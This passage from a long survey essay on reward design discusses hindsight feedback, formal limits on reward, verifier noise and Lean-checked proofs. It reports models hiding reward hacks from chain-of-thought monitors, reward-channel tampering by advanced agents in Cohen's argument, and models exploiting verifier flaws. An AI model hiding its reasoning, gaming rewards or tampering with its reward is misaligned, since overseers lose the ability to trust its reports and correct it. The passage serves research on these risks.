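A language model simulated the outcomes during training, so no customer bought a real television. The researchers' theoretical argument still holds if the adviser's own model of the world generates the outcomes. In their account, the simulated result must not depend on what the adviser said about the product. The designers can ensure this by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. An adviser then gains nothing by persuading a customer that a television has 8K resolution if the result shows that it doesn't.

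The gain came from feedback that the adviser's words couldn't influence. This supports Silver and Sutton's distrust of opinions given before the consequences are known, but it gives little support to the idea that a system needs contact with the world. The simulated customers got their information about the world from a model, which had learned it from text and from the researchers' tables.

Feedback that advisers can't influence isn't enough by itself. Rating them by coin toss, for example, would teach them nothing about televisions. The hindsight feedback also had to carry accurate information about the product, which the customers in the other group lacked. The comparison therefore changed both the timing of the feedback and how much the person giving it knew. A rater who could read the table of features would have caught the lie about the 8K screen before anyone bought anything. Defenders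 of prejudgement can reasonably say that the experiment shows the weakness of an uninformed overseer, which they don't recommend.

"True utility" is also a formula the researchers wrote. It treats every unsuitable product as equally bad, whether it costs $200 or $2,000, and it gives a lower score to someone who pays more for an 8K set with better sound. This is a sensible definition for a shopper who has a fixed requirement and wants to save money, but the researchers could not have learned it from any purchase. The participants' regret doesn't depend on the formula and supports the same conclusion, which makes the result more convincing. But the participants judged products against requirements the researchers had assigned to them.

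Simulated outcomes fixed a problem in the shop but brought one back in the loan experiment because the final scores rewarded different things. In both cases the system's words could affect a decision but not the facts about the product or the applicant. The shop's score rewarded finding a suitable television at a low price, which was close to what the designers wanted, so an adviser could do well only by being useful. The loan experiment's score also rewarded discrimination, so showing the result to the model's overseer passed that fault on.

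Farquhar and colleagues discuss the hindsight study and treat misleading a customer as a single-step problem. They would rather keep judging actions in advance and address such problems by helping overseers evaluate what they see. Hindsight looks better for a shopping assistant, because people can say fairly well what they wanted once they have the product at home. The case for approving plans in advance is stronger for an agent that runs a business for months and can influence its own records, though neither experiment tested anything like that agent.

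### When written reasoning becomes the target

An overseer who judges plans needs to know what the plan is. Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and it often states the model's intentions plainly. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that wrote "Let's hack" before subverting a task. Rewarding good reasoning and penalising bad reasoning seems like an obvious form of process supervision.

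OpenAI found that penalising "bad thoughts" in models' reasoning didn't stop most of the misbehaviour and made the models hide what they intended to do. The company recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning.

Google later measured a similar effect. The figures are from its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed an existing training run. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the result doesn't measure Gemini 4 Argon itself.

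During training, features of the model's solutions that suggested shortcuts (reward hacks) became 26 per cent more common, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Anyone who relied only on the word frequencies would have thought that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

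Google compared this with a similar run that removed this pressure on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The pressure therefore probably caused the model's silence about shortcuts, although with only two small runs, we can't rule out other differences between them.

Written reasoning, like an observed outcome, is a measurement. Evaluators treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer, so they need some theory of when to trust it. Training can change what a model writes about its reasoning without changing what it does. Rewarding reasoning instead of outcomes therefore replaces one fallible record with another, which the model being trained produces itself.

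A penalty isn't the only possible cause of hidden reasoning. In the loan experiment, the researchers once reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still didn't mention nationality but conveyed it through the tone of its summaries, probably because it already tended not to mention it before training began.

*Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes passages of Google's report saying that the company monitors its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but avoids using the monitors' output as a training signal. Google gives up the chance to reward the reasoning, which preserves it as evidence, and an overseer can still reject a bad plan or investigate how the model came to make it.

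Some accidents at AI companies suggest that letting the reward function see a small share of a model's chains of thought may do little damage. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training several Claude models. OpenAI found that it had made a similar mistake and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected its ability to monitor the models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that conclusion. The damage a penalty does presumably depends on how often it applies and how much the model gains by avoiding it.

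Hiding a model's reasoning from the reward may not completely protect that reasoning from training pressure. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* tested this in small artificial tasks by penalising models for admitting in their final output that they had cheated in a particular way. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, although the penalty did not apply there.

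## Formal results on whether measured outcomes determine the goal

The experiments on scoring plans and written reasoning tested particular models, and their results may not hold for others. A theorem applies to every learner that meets its assumptions, however capable. Several theorems are relevant to whether a record of outcomes can determine what a learner should aim for, and they build on a simpler point about what a reward number means.

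### What a reward number means

Abel and Ho's point that a reward gets its meaning from preferences draws on linguistics, which separates an expression's form (syntax) from its meaning (semantics). "Rex chased the neighbor's cat" and "The neighbor's cat was chased by Rex" differ in form but mean the same thing. A reward of 7 is likewise only a form, and preferences give it its meaning.

A single reward isn't enough to identify the designers' goal, because the preferences that a set of rewards expresses depend on how the learner adds them up. Suppose the health assistant gets −1 for each day until its user reaches a fitness target, when the episode ends. It earns the highest total by getting the user there quickly. If the designers add 2 to every daily reward, the assistant gets +1 for each day short of the target, so it does best by keeping the user unfit for as long as possible. Under GRPO,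 adding 2 to every score in a group changes nothing.

### Tasks that no reward can express

A designer who knows exactly what she wants may still be unable to express it in rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who maximises whatever reward she gives him. Bob follows a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. Alice's reward is "Markov", meaning it can depend on the current situation, the action and the next situation, but not on anything earlier.

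The paper considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of the sequences of situations and actions that policies produce. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if each of them earns a higher expected total than every unacceptable one. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to earn equal totals. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that, in some environments, no Markov reward can express.

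One of the paper's examples has a structure that is easy to transfer to the health assistant. Suppose it recommends either a walk or a rest each morning and again each evening, and the user wants exactly one walk a day. Let $m_w$ and $m_r$ be the morning rewards for walking and resting, and $e_w$ and $e_r$ the evening ones. The two acceptable policies earn $m_w + e_r$ and $m_r + e_w$. The two unacceptable ones, walking twice and resting twice, earn $m_w + e_w$ and $m_r + e_r$. But

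$$(m_w + e_r) + (m_r + e_w) = (m_w + e_w) + (m_r + e_r)$$

so the acceptable policies can't both beat the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers the designers choose.

The difficulty goes away if the description of the assistant's evening situation includes whether the user has already walked that day. The theorem therefore mainly shows that a reward can express only distinctions that the designers have built into the description of the world. Inexpressible tasks aren't confined to contrived cases. Abel and colleagues found some in nearly every setting they tried when they drew random tasks for small environments, typically with four situations and three actions.

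They also give an efficient procedure that takes a task and an environment and either produces a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. The procedure can't supply the task, because the task is one of its inputs. The environment matters because, as another of their theorems shows, a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. Alice therefore needs a goal and accurate beliefs about which environment Bob will end up in.

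### Preferences that a reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

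- Completeness: for any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference is allowed, but having no view at all isn't.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin that gives A on heads and C on tails is better than the same coin with B on heads.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

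Preferences that meet these four conditions have a utility function $u$, which assigns numbers to histories so that better gambles have higher expected utility. One could then reward each step by how much it raises utility, but that reward might depend on everything that had happened before. The fifth condition, "temporal γ-indifference", removes this dependence. If the same experience $t$ comes before both A and B, the strength of the preference between them may change only by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. The theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$, both depending only on the latest experience, such that

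$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

represents them, where $t \cdot h$ is the history $h$ with $t$ placed in front and an empty history has zero utility.

The user who wants one walk a day breaks the fifth condition. This user prefers an evening walk to an evening rest, but prefers the rest after a morning walk. The morning walk reverses the preference, whereas a factor between 0 and 1 can only weaken or remove it.

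Some users' preferences may also fail the first condition. Bowling and colleagues mention virtues such as justice and mercy, which some people think are impossible to rank against each other. An angina patient might likewise have no settled view on how much tiredness they would accept in exchange for a slower heart rate, in which case an engineer who writes a reward makes that judgement for them.

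The theorem derives a reward from preferences. The preferences can be the learner's or a designer's, so the theorem doesn't rule out creatures whose goals came from natural selection. But someone who has a year of pulse readings and no preference among them can't use it to get a reward.

### A record that may be wrong

Suppose the designers do know what they want, and the only difficulty is that the learner sees an imperfect record of it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyse this case with three functions. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ is how good situation $s$ really is by the designers' standards, so it corresponds to the intended reward. The observed reward $\hat R(s)$ is the number that reaches the learner. The corruption function $C_s$ turns one into the other:

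$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

If walking has a true reward of 1 and the watch's reading also leads to a reward of 1, the corruption function leaves the reward unchanged. If taking the beta-blocker has a true reward of 0 but also gets 1, the function has changed a 0 to a 1. Software bugs, faulty sensors, deceived supervisors and badly chosen measures all count as corruption in this sense.

The paper judges a learner by its regret, measured here in true reward and against the best policy for someone who knows the facts. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a class of possible worlds, and let $\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t)$ be the regret of policy $\pi$ after $t$ steps from situation $s_0$, in whichever of those worlds is worst for it. Suppose that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that the class includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function.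 Then for every policy, starting point and length of time,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \pi, s_0, t) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\check\pi}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal{M}, \check\pi, s_0, t)$$

In words, no policy's worst case is less than half as bad as the worst case of the worst policy there is.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, the true reward is $1 - \dot R(s)$, so good situations become bad ones, and a different corruption function exactly cancels the change. The learner therefore observes the same rewards in both worlds and must behave the same way. At each step, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so doing better in one world means doing worse in the other.

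For example, suppose the assistant gives 100 recommendations, each either walking or the drug, and the recorded reward is always 1. In one world, walking is worth 1 and the drug 0. In another, the values are reversed. An assistant that always recommends walking has a regret of 0 in the first world and 100 in the second, and one that always recommends the drug has the reverse. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of 50 in both. No assistant can guarantee an expected regret below 50, however long it studies its rewards.

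Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising, since a record that might be corrupt in any way need have no connection with the truth, though nobody assumes a watch is that unreliable. The theorem is useful because it shows that the connection has to come from somewhere other than the rewards. It therefore supports the second part of evaluator theory, the belief that the measurement tracks the outcome. It can't help with the third part, whether the outcome is worth having, because it assumes a true reward.

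### Assumptions that escape the theorem

The designers might assume that corruption is rare. The paper formalises this by supposing that some situations are safe, meaning that their records are certainly correct, and that at most $q$ of the others are corrupt. This assumption doesn't guarantee that a learner that maximises its recorded reward will do well. In some classes of worlds with only two corrupt situations, such a learner eventually loses an average of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of situations that aren't guaranteed safe. With 100 such situations, the loss is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

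A learner that knows about the corruption and tries to allow for it can do just as badly. After exploring, it will usually prefer one situation to all the others. But if just two of the recorded rewards are false, that situation might really be the worst, and the one with the lowest recorded reward might be the best.

An ordinary learner sees the reward for a situation only while it is in that situation. It sees the score for taking the drug only when the user is taking the drug, which is when the pulse is misleading. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider "decoupled" feedback, which lets a learner in one situation learn about the value of another. This feedback can come from watching an expert's choices, from stories about people's lives, or from an occasional careful evaluation by a supervisor.

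With decoupled feedback, the learner can find the true reward in finite expected time if it can observe each situation's value either from at least one safe situation or from more than $2q$ situations, of which at most $q$ are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote must give the right answer. The average regret of a learner that seeks true reward then shrinks to zero.

Suppose five clinics report on the drug to the assistant, and at most two of them report falsely. At least three then report correctly that the drug doesn't improve fitness, so the assistant can believe the majority without knowing which clinics are unreliable. A single laboratory that it knows to be reliable would also be enough. But if all five clinics judge fitness by pulse, more than two report falsely and the majority is wrong. Isaac similarly argued that agreement between measurement methods doesn't support assumptions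 they all share.

These assumptions are much weaker than a theory of fitness. "At most two of these five are wrong" contains no claims about hearts, drugs or exercise. Proponents of learning from outcomes can fairly take some encouragement from how much the learner can work out from such weak assumptions, although the learner can't check the limit of two by counting votes.

### Reward that follows the outcome or the record

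A perfectly accurate record leaves a different ambiguity. Suppose the assistant has been through 1,000 training episodes, and every time the watch showed a lower pulse the user really had become fitter. The reward was 1 in those episodes and 0 in the rest. Someone who wants to know what earns the reward could propose either of two hypotheses:

- The reward follows the outcome, so improving fitness earns a 1.
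- The reward follows the record, so a lower number in the database earns a 1.

Both predict all 1,000 rewards equally well. Bayes's rule multiplies the initial odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses give to the data, and here that ratio is 1 in every episode. Someone who started out 90 per cent confident in the first hypothesis has odds of

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times 1^{1000} = 9$$

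and is still 90 per cent confident at the end. A million more episodes of the same sort would make no difference.

A single episode in which the hypotheses predict different rewards would distinguish between them. Suppose a user takes a beta-blocker, the recorded pulse falls, and an oxygen test shows that the user is no fitter. If each hypothesis is wrong about the reward 1 per cent of the time, a reward of 0 raises the odds in favour of the outcome hypothesis to $9 \times 99 = 891$ to 1. A reward of 1 lowers them to $9 / 99$, or 1 to 11, and confidence in the outcome hypothesis falls from 90 to about 8 per cent.

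This works only if someone knows, from a source other than the watch, that the user is no fitter. Without the oxygen test, the episode looks like all the others. Sellars would add that the test result is evidence only for someone who already knows what such tests indicate.

An episode in which the two hypotheses differ can also lead the assistant to the wrong one if nobody corrects the reward. The assistant's scoring rule uses the database, so it gives a reward of 1 after the drug, and the test supports the hypothesis about the record. To get the other result, the designers have to notice the discrepancy and set the reward to 0 themselves.

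### Agents that run the test themselves

An agent capable enough to notice the ambiguity could look for such an episode on its own. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that this would be dangerous. Cohen explains their thought experiment in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

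The box removes every problem of measuring or defining what is good, but the agent still can't tell from past rewards whether they depend on the state of the world or on the picture in front of the camera. It could find out by putting a card with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The reward would be 1, and the agent would learn that rewards depend on the picture.

If the designers spotted the card and sent a 0 instead, the agent still couldn't rule out the hypothesis that reward follows whatever comes through the physical channel, because the 0 would come through that channel too. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", meaning that it can't distinguish the reward from what the reward is about.

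This ambiguity alone does not make an agent dangerous. Cohen defends the paper's six assumptions in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, and discusses where they might fail.

| Assumption about an advanced agent | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| It forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do | It might never form any about where reward comes from |
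| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Designers might make it pessimistic, or keep it close to imitating people |
| It has no large built-in bias against the record hypothesis | It might have seen nothing but chessboards |
| Testing the two hypotheses costs it little | It might care only about the near future, or have stopped learning |
| What nobody can rule out in theory is probably possible for it | Designers might seal it in with its operator for each episode |
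| It can beat weaker opponents where winning is possible | It might never become that capable |

The fourth row favours MONA, whose agents have no training incentive to give up reward now for a discovery that would increase reward later. The third row bears most directly on prior theory. A learner with a strong enough bias towards the outcome would dismiss the record hypothesis before seeing any data. Cohen agrees that a program that has only played chess probably has such a bias, since "winning at chess" is a much simpler explanation of its rewards than the contents of a memory cell in a computer. Cohen doubts that agents in the physical world would have it, because they need detailed models of that world anyway.

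Critics have mostly disputed the first row. *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would choose being rewarded without eating pizza over eating pizza without being rewarded. The essay argues that training doesn't usually produce such agents, because reward shapes an agent's habits without becoming its goal. A later note restricts the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly from rewards. GRPO is one such method, and a model trained with it needn't receive its rewards as input, so it may never reason about what they depend on.

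Cohen replies that an agent can't do some tasks well without wondering what earns reward. An agent that plays a stream of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each, has to work out in its first attempts what earns points. This argument seems right for agents that see their scores and must learn from them as they go, but much less compelling for a health assistant that receives its rewards only as changes to its parameters. Cohen's estimate of at least a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe, if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, also rests on personal probabilities for these assumptions and for what governments will do, rather than on a proof.

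However, the critics' point doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the designers are in the same position as Cohen's agent when they look back over the 1,000 episodes. Their model may have learned habits that improve fitness or habits that lower the recorded pulse, and it would have received the same rewards either way.

### Goals inferred from what people do

Designers who don't trust themselves to write a reward could have the learner infer one by watching people. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised this method, called inverse reinforcement learning, in 2000. They showed that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, because it makes every behaviour optimal.

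More varied observations can help identify the goal. A user who walks every morning may want to be fit, to get some air or to exercise the dog. If the walks stop when the dog goes to kennels for two weeks, exercising the dog becomes a much more likely explanation. But this inference assumes that the user chooses sensibly, given what they want.

In a 2018 paper, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption and treated behaviour as the joint product of a goal and a "planner", meaning whatever process turns goals into actions. Suppose a user takes a beta-blocker every day and never exercises. The user may want a slow pulse and act sensibly, want a fast pulse and always do the opposite of what would achieve it, or want nothing in particular and act out of habit. All three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching the user in new circumstances can't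 distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simplicity isn't enough to identify the true explanation of someone's behaviour. The perverse explanation is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is hardly more complicated. The true explanation for most people is more complicated than either, since they have several goals and pursue them with a mixture of skill, error and forgetfulness. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs some "normative" assumptions, such as what counts as a mistake, which no amount of observed behaviour can supply.

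People rarely notice that they make such assumptions about each other, because they share most of them, but they share fewer with a machine. In 2023 Sunayana Rane, Mark Ho, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths showed that a learner can systematically misread people's values if it doesn't know which concepts they plan with. Suppose a user chooses a drug that lowers the pulse by 20 beats per minute over a walking routine that lowers it by 5 but also improves fitness. A learner that assumes the user fully understands both options will infer that they care little about fitness. But the user may care a great deal about fitness and have chosen the drug because they think being fit means having a slow pulse.

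Rane and her colleagues propose that the learner infer a person's concepts and values together. Their experiments suggest that people do something like this when they interpret each other. This approach should help in the example, because the learner would consider both explanations and might ask a question that tells them apart. The learner would still need some prior idea of which concepts people might have, much as inverse reward design needs a theory of designers' choices.

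### Observation and intervention

It is equally hard to tell from an AI system's behaviour what its answers depend on. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked whether AI agents that answer questions about biological data get their answers from the data. In one run, they deleted the gene that identifies endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, from the dataset and then asked the agent to name it. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing but answered PECAM1 anyway, and the benchmark marked this as fully correct.

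A formal proof shows that an evaluator cannot tell from observation alone whether an agent would repeat its old answer if the data changed. For any observed run, including every command the agent issued and its final answer, there are two possible agents that would have produced exactly that run, but if the data changed, one would follow the new data and the other would repeat its old answer. An evaluator who sees only the original run must therefore give both agents the same score.

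Zhang and Li's remedy is to change the data. For each question, they made one version that left the evidence intact, one that removed it, and one that reversed it to support a different answer. They used a statistic chosen in advance for each question to check that every edit had the intended effect. They counted a correct answer as "evidence-grounded" only if the agent also changed its answer or objected when the evidence was removed, and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed.

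On 18 questions about single cells, agents based on Anthropic's Claude models were right 95 per cent of the time with the data and 83 per cent without it. Only 41 per cent of their answers were both correct and grounded in the evidence. On the ten tasks where the researchers tested hiding the gene names, doing so raised the share of runs that followed reversed evidence from 58 to 93 per cent, so the agents' prior knowledge had probably been competing with the data.

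These interventions distinguish between two explanations of an agent's answers, as the beta-blocker episode does for the reward. The explanations had made the same predictions in every earlier case, and the researchers created one in which the predictions differed. Both required someone to know the right result independently, which here meant knowing which statistic should decide each question. The benchmark's own answer key would have given no credit to an agent that followed the reversed data.

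Zhang and Li's argument also limits how much an intervention can establish, because two agents could respond identically to all three versions of the data and differ on a fourth. Testing can show that an answer doesn't depend on the evidence, or that it does in the cases tested, but extending the result to other cases requires assuming they are similar.

### How much has to be assumed

These results all show that some prior assumption is necessary, but not how little would be enough. Everitt and his co-authors give sufficient conditions for learning the true reward and mention that slightly weaker ones would also work, but they don't identify the weakest.

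In the case of the 1,000 episodes, the answer depends on how much each choice is worth. Suppose an agent can't test the two hypotheses and has to choose between raising fitness and lowering the recorded pulse. If each choice is worth 1 under its own hypothesis and 0 under the other, raising fitness is the better choice even if the agent is only 51 per cent confident in the outcome hypothesis. But if lowering the recorded pulse is worth 20 under its hypothesis and raising fitness is worth only 3 under the other, the agent needs to be about 87 per cent confident. At 90 per cent, raising fitness has the higher expected value, 2.7 against 2, while at 80 per cent lowering the recorded pulse does, 4 against 2.4.

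Odds of 9 to 1 that the reward tracks the outcome rather than the record are not enough for an agent that can run tests. Those odds hold through any number of episodes in which the record and the outcome agree, but one or two episodes in which they differ and the reward follows the record will overturn them. The designers therefore have to keep such episodes out of training or make sure that someone corrects the reward when they occur.

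Language models probably start with some bias towards the outcome, because in the text they learned from, people who ask to get fitter nearly always mean their bodies rather than a database entry. The theorems apply whatever the source of the bias, but only experiments can show whether it is strong enough to persist through training.

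## Answers checked by machine and forecasts settled by events

If any outcomes can act as rewards without prior evaluator theory, machine-checked answers and settled forecasts are the most likely candidates. A proof is either valid or invalid, and an election has a winner regardless of what anyone predicted, whereas a falling pulse is a debatable sign of fitness.

### Proofs that a computer accepts

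A formal proof includes every step, even those that mathematicians usually leave for their readers to fill in. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that such a proof is checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which in practice takes a computer. Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks every step and rejects any proof with a gap.

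This makes Lean an attractive source of training signals. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early attempt, in which a language model proposed proofs, Lean checked them, and the successful ones became new training data. After eight rounds the model solved 41.2 per cent of the problems in a standard benchmark, compared with a previous best of 29.3 per cent. People did not grade the proofs, but they had collected the statements for the model to prove.

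AI systems now prove much harder theorems. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 per cent came with Lean code. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the papers a day after their release because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code.

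In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and had "full confidence" in the result.

No panel of experts could have graded that proof step by step. The kernel accepts a valid step whether or not anyone understands it, so Silver and Sutton's argument against prejudgement seems entirely right for proofs.

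The kernel is still software, and Lean has had a bug that affected its soundness, meaning its ability to reject false proofs. But programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. When these versions agree on a proof, that is the kind of agreement between separate methods that Isaac thought could support a measurement.

### What the checker certifies

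The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement but, as Gupta and Joshi point out, not that the statement captures the intended problem.

Suppose someone wants a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In typing the statement, they mistakenly require the number to be both greater than 2 and less than 2. No such number exists, so the statement has no counterexamples and can be proved in a line or two. Lean correctly accepts the proof, and a model in training gets a reward of 1 without having proved anything about primes.

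Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks of formal problems that found such mistakes. It produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them backed by mechanical proof. Some statements were vacuous, like the Goldbach example, while others were impossible to prove, so a model could never have earned the reward for them.

In research mathematics, the gap is more often between the Lean code and the paper it accompanies. According to a passage from Xena's post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who saw "checked in Lean" on the first page could easily have thought that the paper's main theorem had been checked.

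OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, has a similar mismatch. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

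The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, a framework in physics, is about which statement was proved. In a press release, OpenAI presented its proof that the theory exists as part of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a 2026 blog post, replies that the proof establishes only "weak existence", which the problem's official description rules out unless the solver also establishes further properties. If so, Lean checked the proof correctly, but OpenAI described a different theorem in its press release.

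Checking that a formal statement matches its intended meaning takes human judgement, but far less than checking a proof does. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, fits into one sentence: every non-trivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of 1/2. News Maven's *17 million lines of code to solve a 167-year-old enigma* reports that the Lean community confirmed that the formal theorem matched the standard statement. People had to understand only the statement, and Lean's kernel could check the proof.

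Training requires many questions, however, so designers may want a model to translate them too. Gupta and Joshi cite a pipeline that translates ordinary answers into Lean before trying to prove them. About 15 per cent of the answers it accepted were wrong, presumably largely because of the translation. But training can evidently tolerate some errors, since one model averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks when researchers used the pipeline to decide which answers to reward, compared with 35.56 when they used the correct answers.

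### Mistakes that average out

Most verifiers are less strict than Lean. They can reward wrong answers (false positives) or reject right ones (false negatives). Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of these errors.

| Verifier | Usual error | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that compares final answers | Rejects right answers | 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500 |
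| Tests that run a program | Accept wrong programs | An attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks |
| A language model acting as judge | Accepts wrong answers | 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives on MATH-500 |

MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems. Each row has exceptions. For instance, tests written by a language model often reject correct programs.

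Let $r^*$ be the intended reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the verifier gives. If $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and right answers earn 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the 0.1 that both kinds of answer receive makes no difference. The remaining gap of 0.6 is the signal, and a perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. Gupta and Joshi call this quantity $J$:

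$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^- = 1 - 0.1 - 0.3 = 0.6$$

The model should still learn to give right answers, but more slowly. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the exact figure.) A coin toss has two error rates of 0.5, so $J$ is 0 and its scores contain no signal. If $J$ is below 0, training favours wrong answers.

Researchers trained Alibaba's small language model Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards reversed on 40 per cent of the questions. The reversed rewards cancelled much of the effect of the correct ones, leaving a net training signal of about a fifth of its full strength. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent when every reward was correct.

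This helps the case for outcomes, because an evaluator's theory of how the measurement tracks the outcome doesn't have to be very good, so long as its mistakes are random and it is right more often than wrong. But the result may not carry over to other models. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, collapsed when researchers reversed 30 per cent of the rewards, even though $J$ was 0.4. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve even on random rewards, which makes it harder to tell how much they learned from noisy rewards.

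### Mistakes that a model can repeat

The formula assumes that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, not on anything else the model writes. In another experiment, researchers planted an error in a verifier for arithmetic problems so that it rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with a sound verifier.

Training can make an error like this more common, even if it looks negligible beforehand. Suppose one wrong answer in a hundred contains the word, so the false-positive rate is 0.01 and $J$ is 0.99. When such an answer appears in a group with some failures, it gets a positive advantage, and the update makes the word more common. The model can't learn to reproduce a random false positive, but this one depends on a word that it can easily learn to repeat.

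The damage from a planted reward error depends on how reliably it rewards the flawed answers and how often the model happens to produce them. When the error rewarded answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. An error that gave the reward only half the time didn't cause this harm, because the model didn't learn to exploit it.

These errors occur even when nobody plants them. Language models acting as judges sometimes approve an answer that is just a colon. In one study, 94 per cent of the outputs from a model trained against such a judge ended up as the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

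Silver and Sutton hope that a little human feedback can correct a faulty reward. Gupta and Joshi's review includes a test of a similar idea, in which a trusted checker replaced the faulty one at intervals. Using the trusted checker on every tenth training step turned some permanent plateaus into delays. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Planted errors may be unusually easy to exploit, and people could also repair a faulty verifier once they noticed the problem, but correcting half of all training steps takes more than a little feedback.

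### Why a forecast can be its own test

Forecasting seems to need no answer key. A model gives a probability that something will happen, everyone waits, and the event settles the matter. The usual measure is the Brier score, which Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, define as

$$(p - y)^2$$

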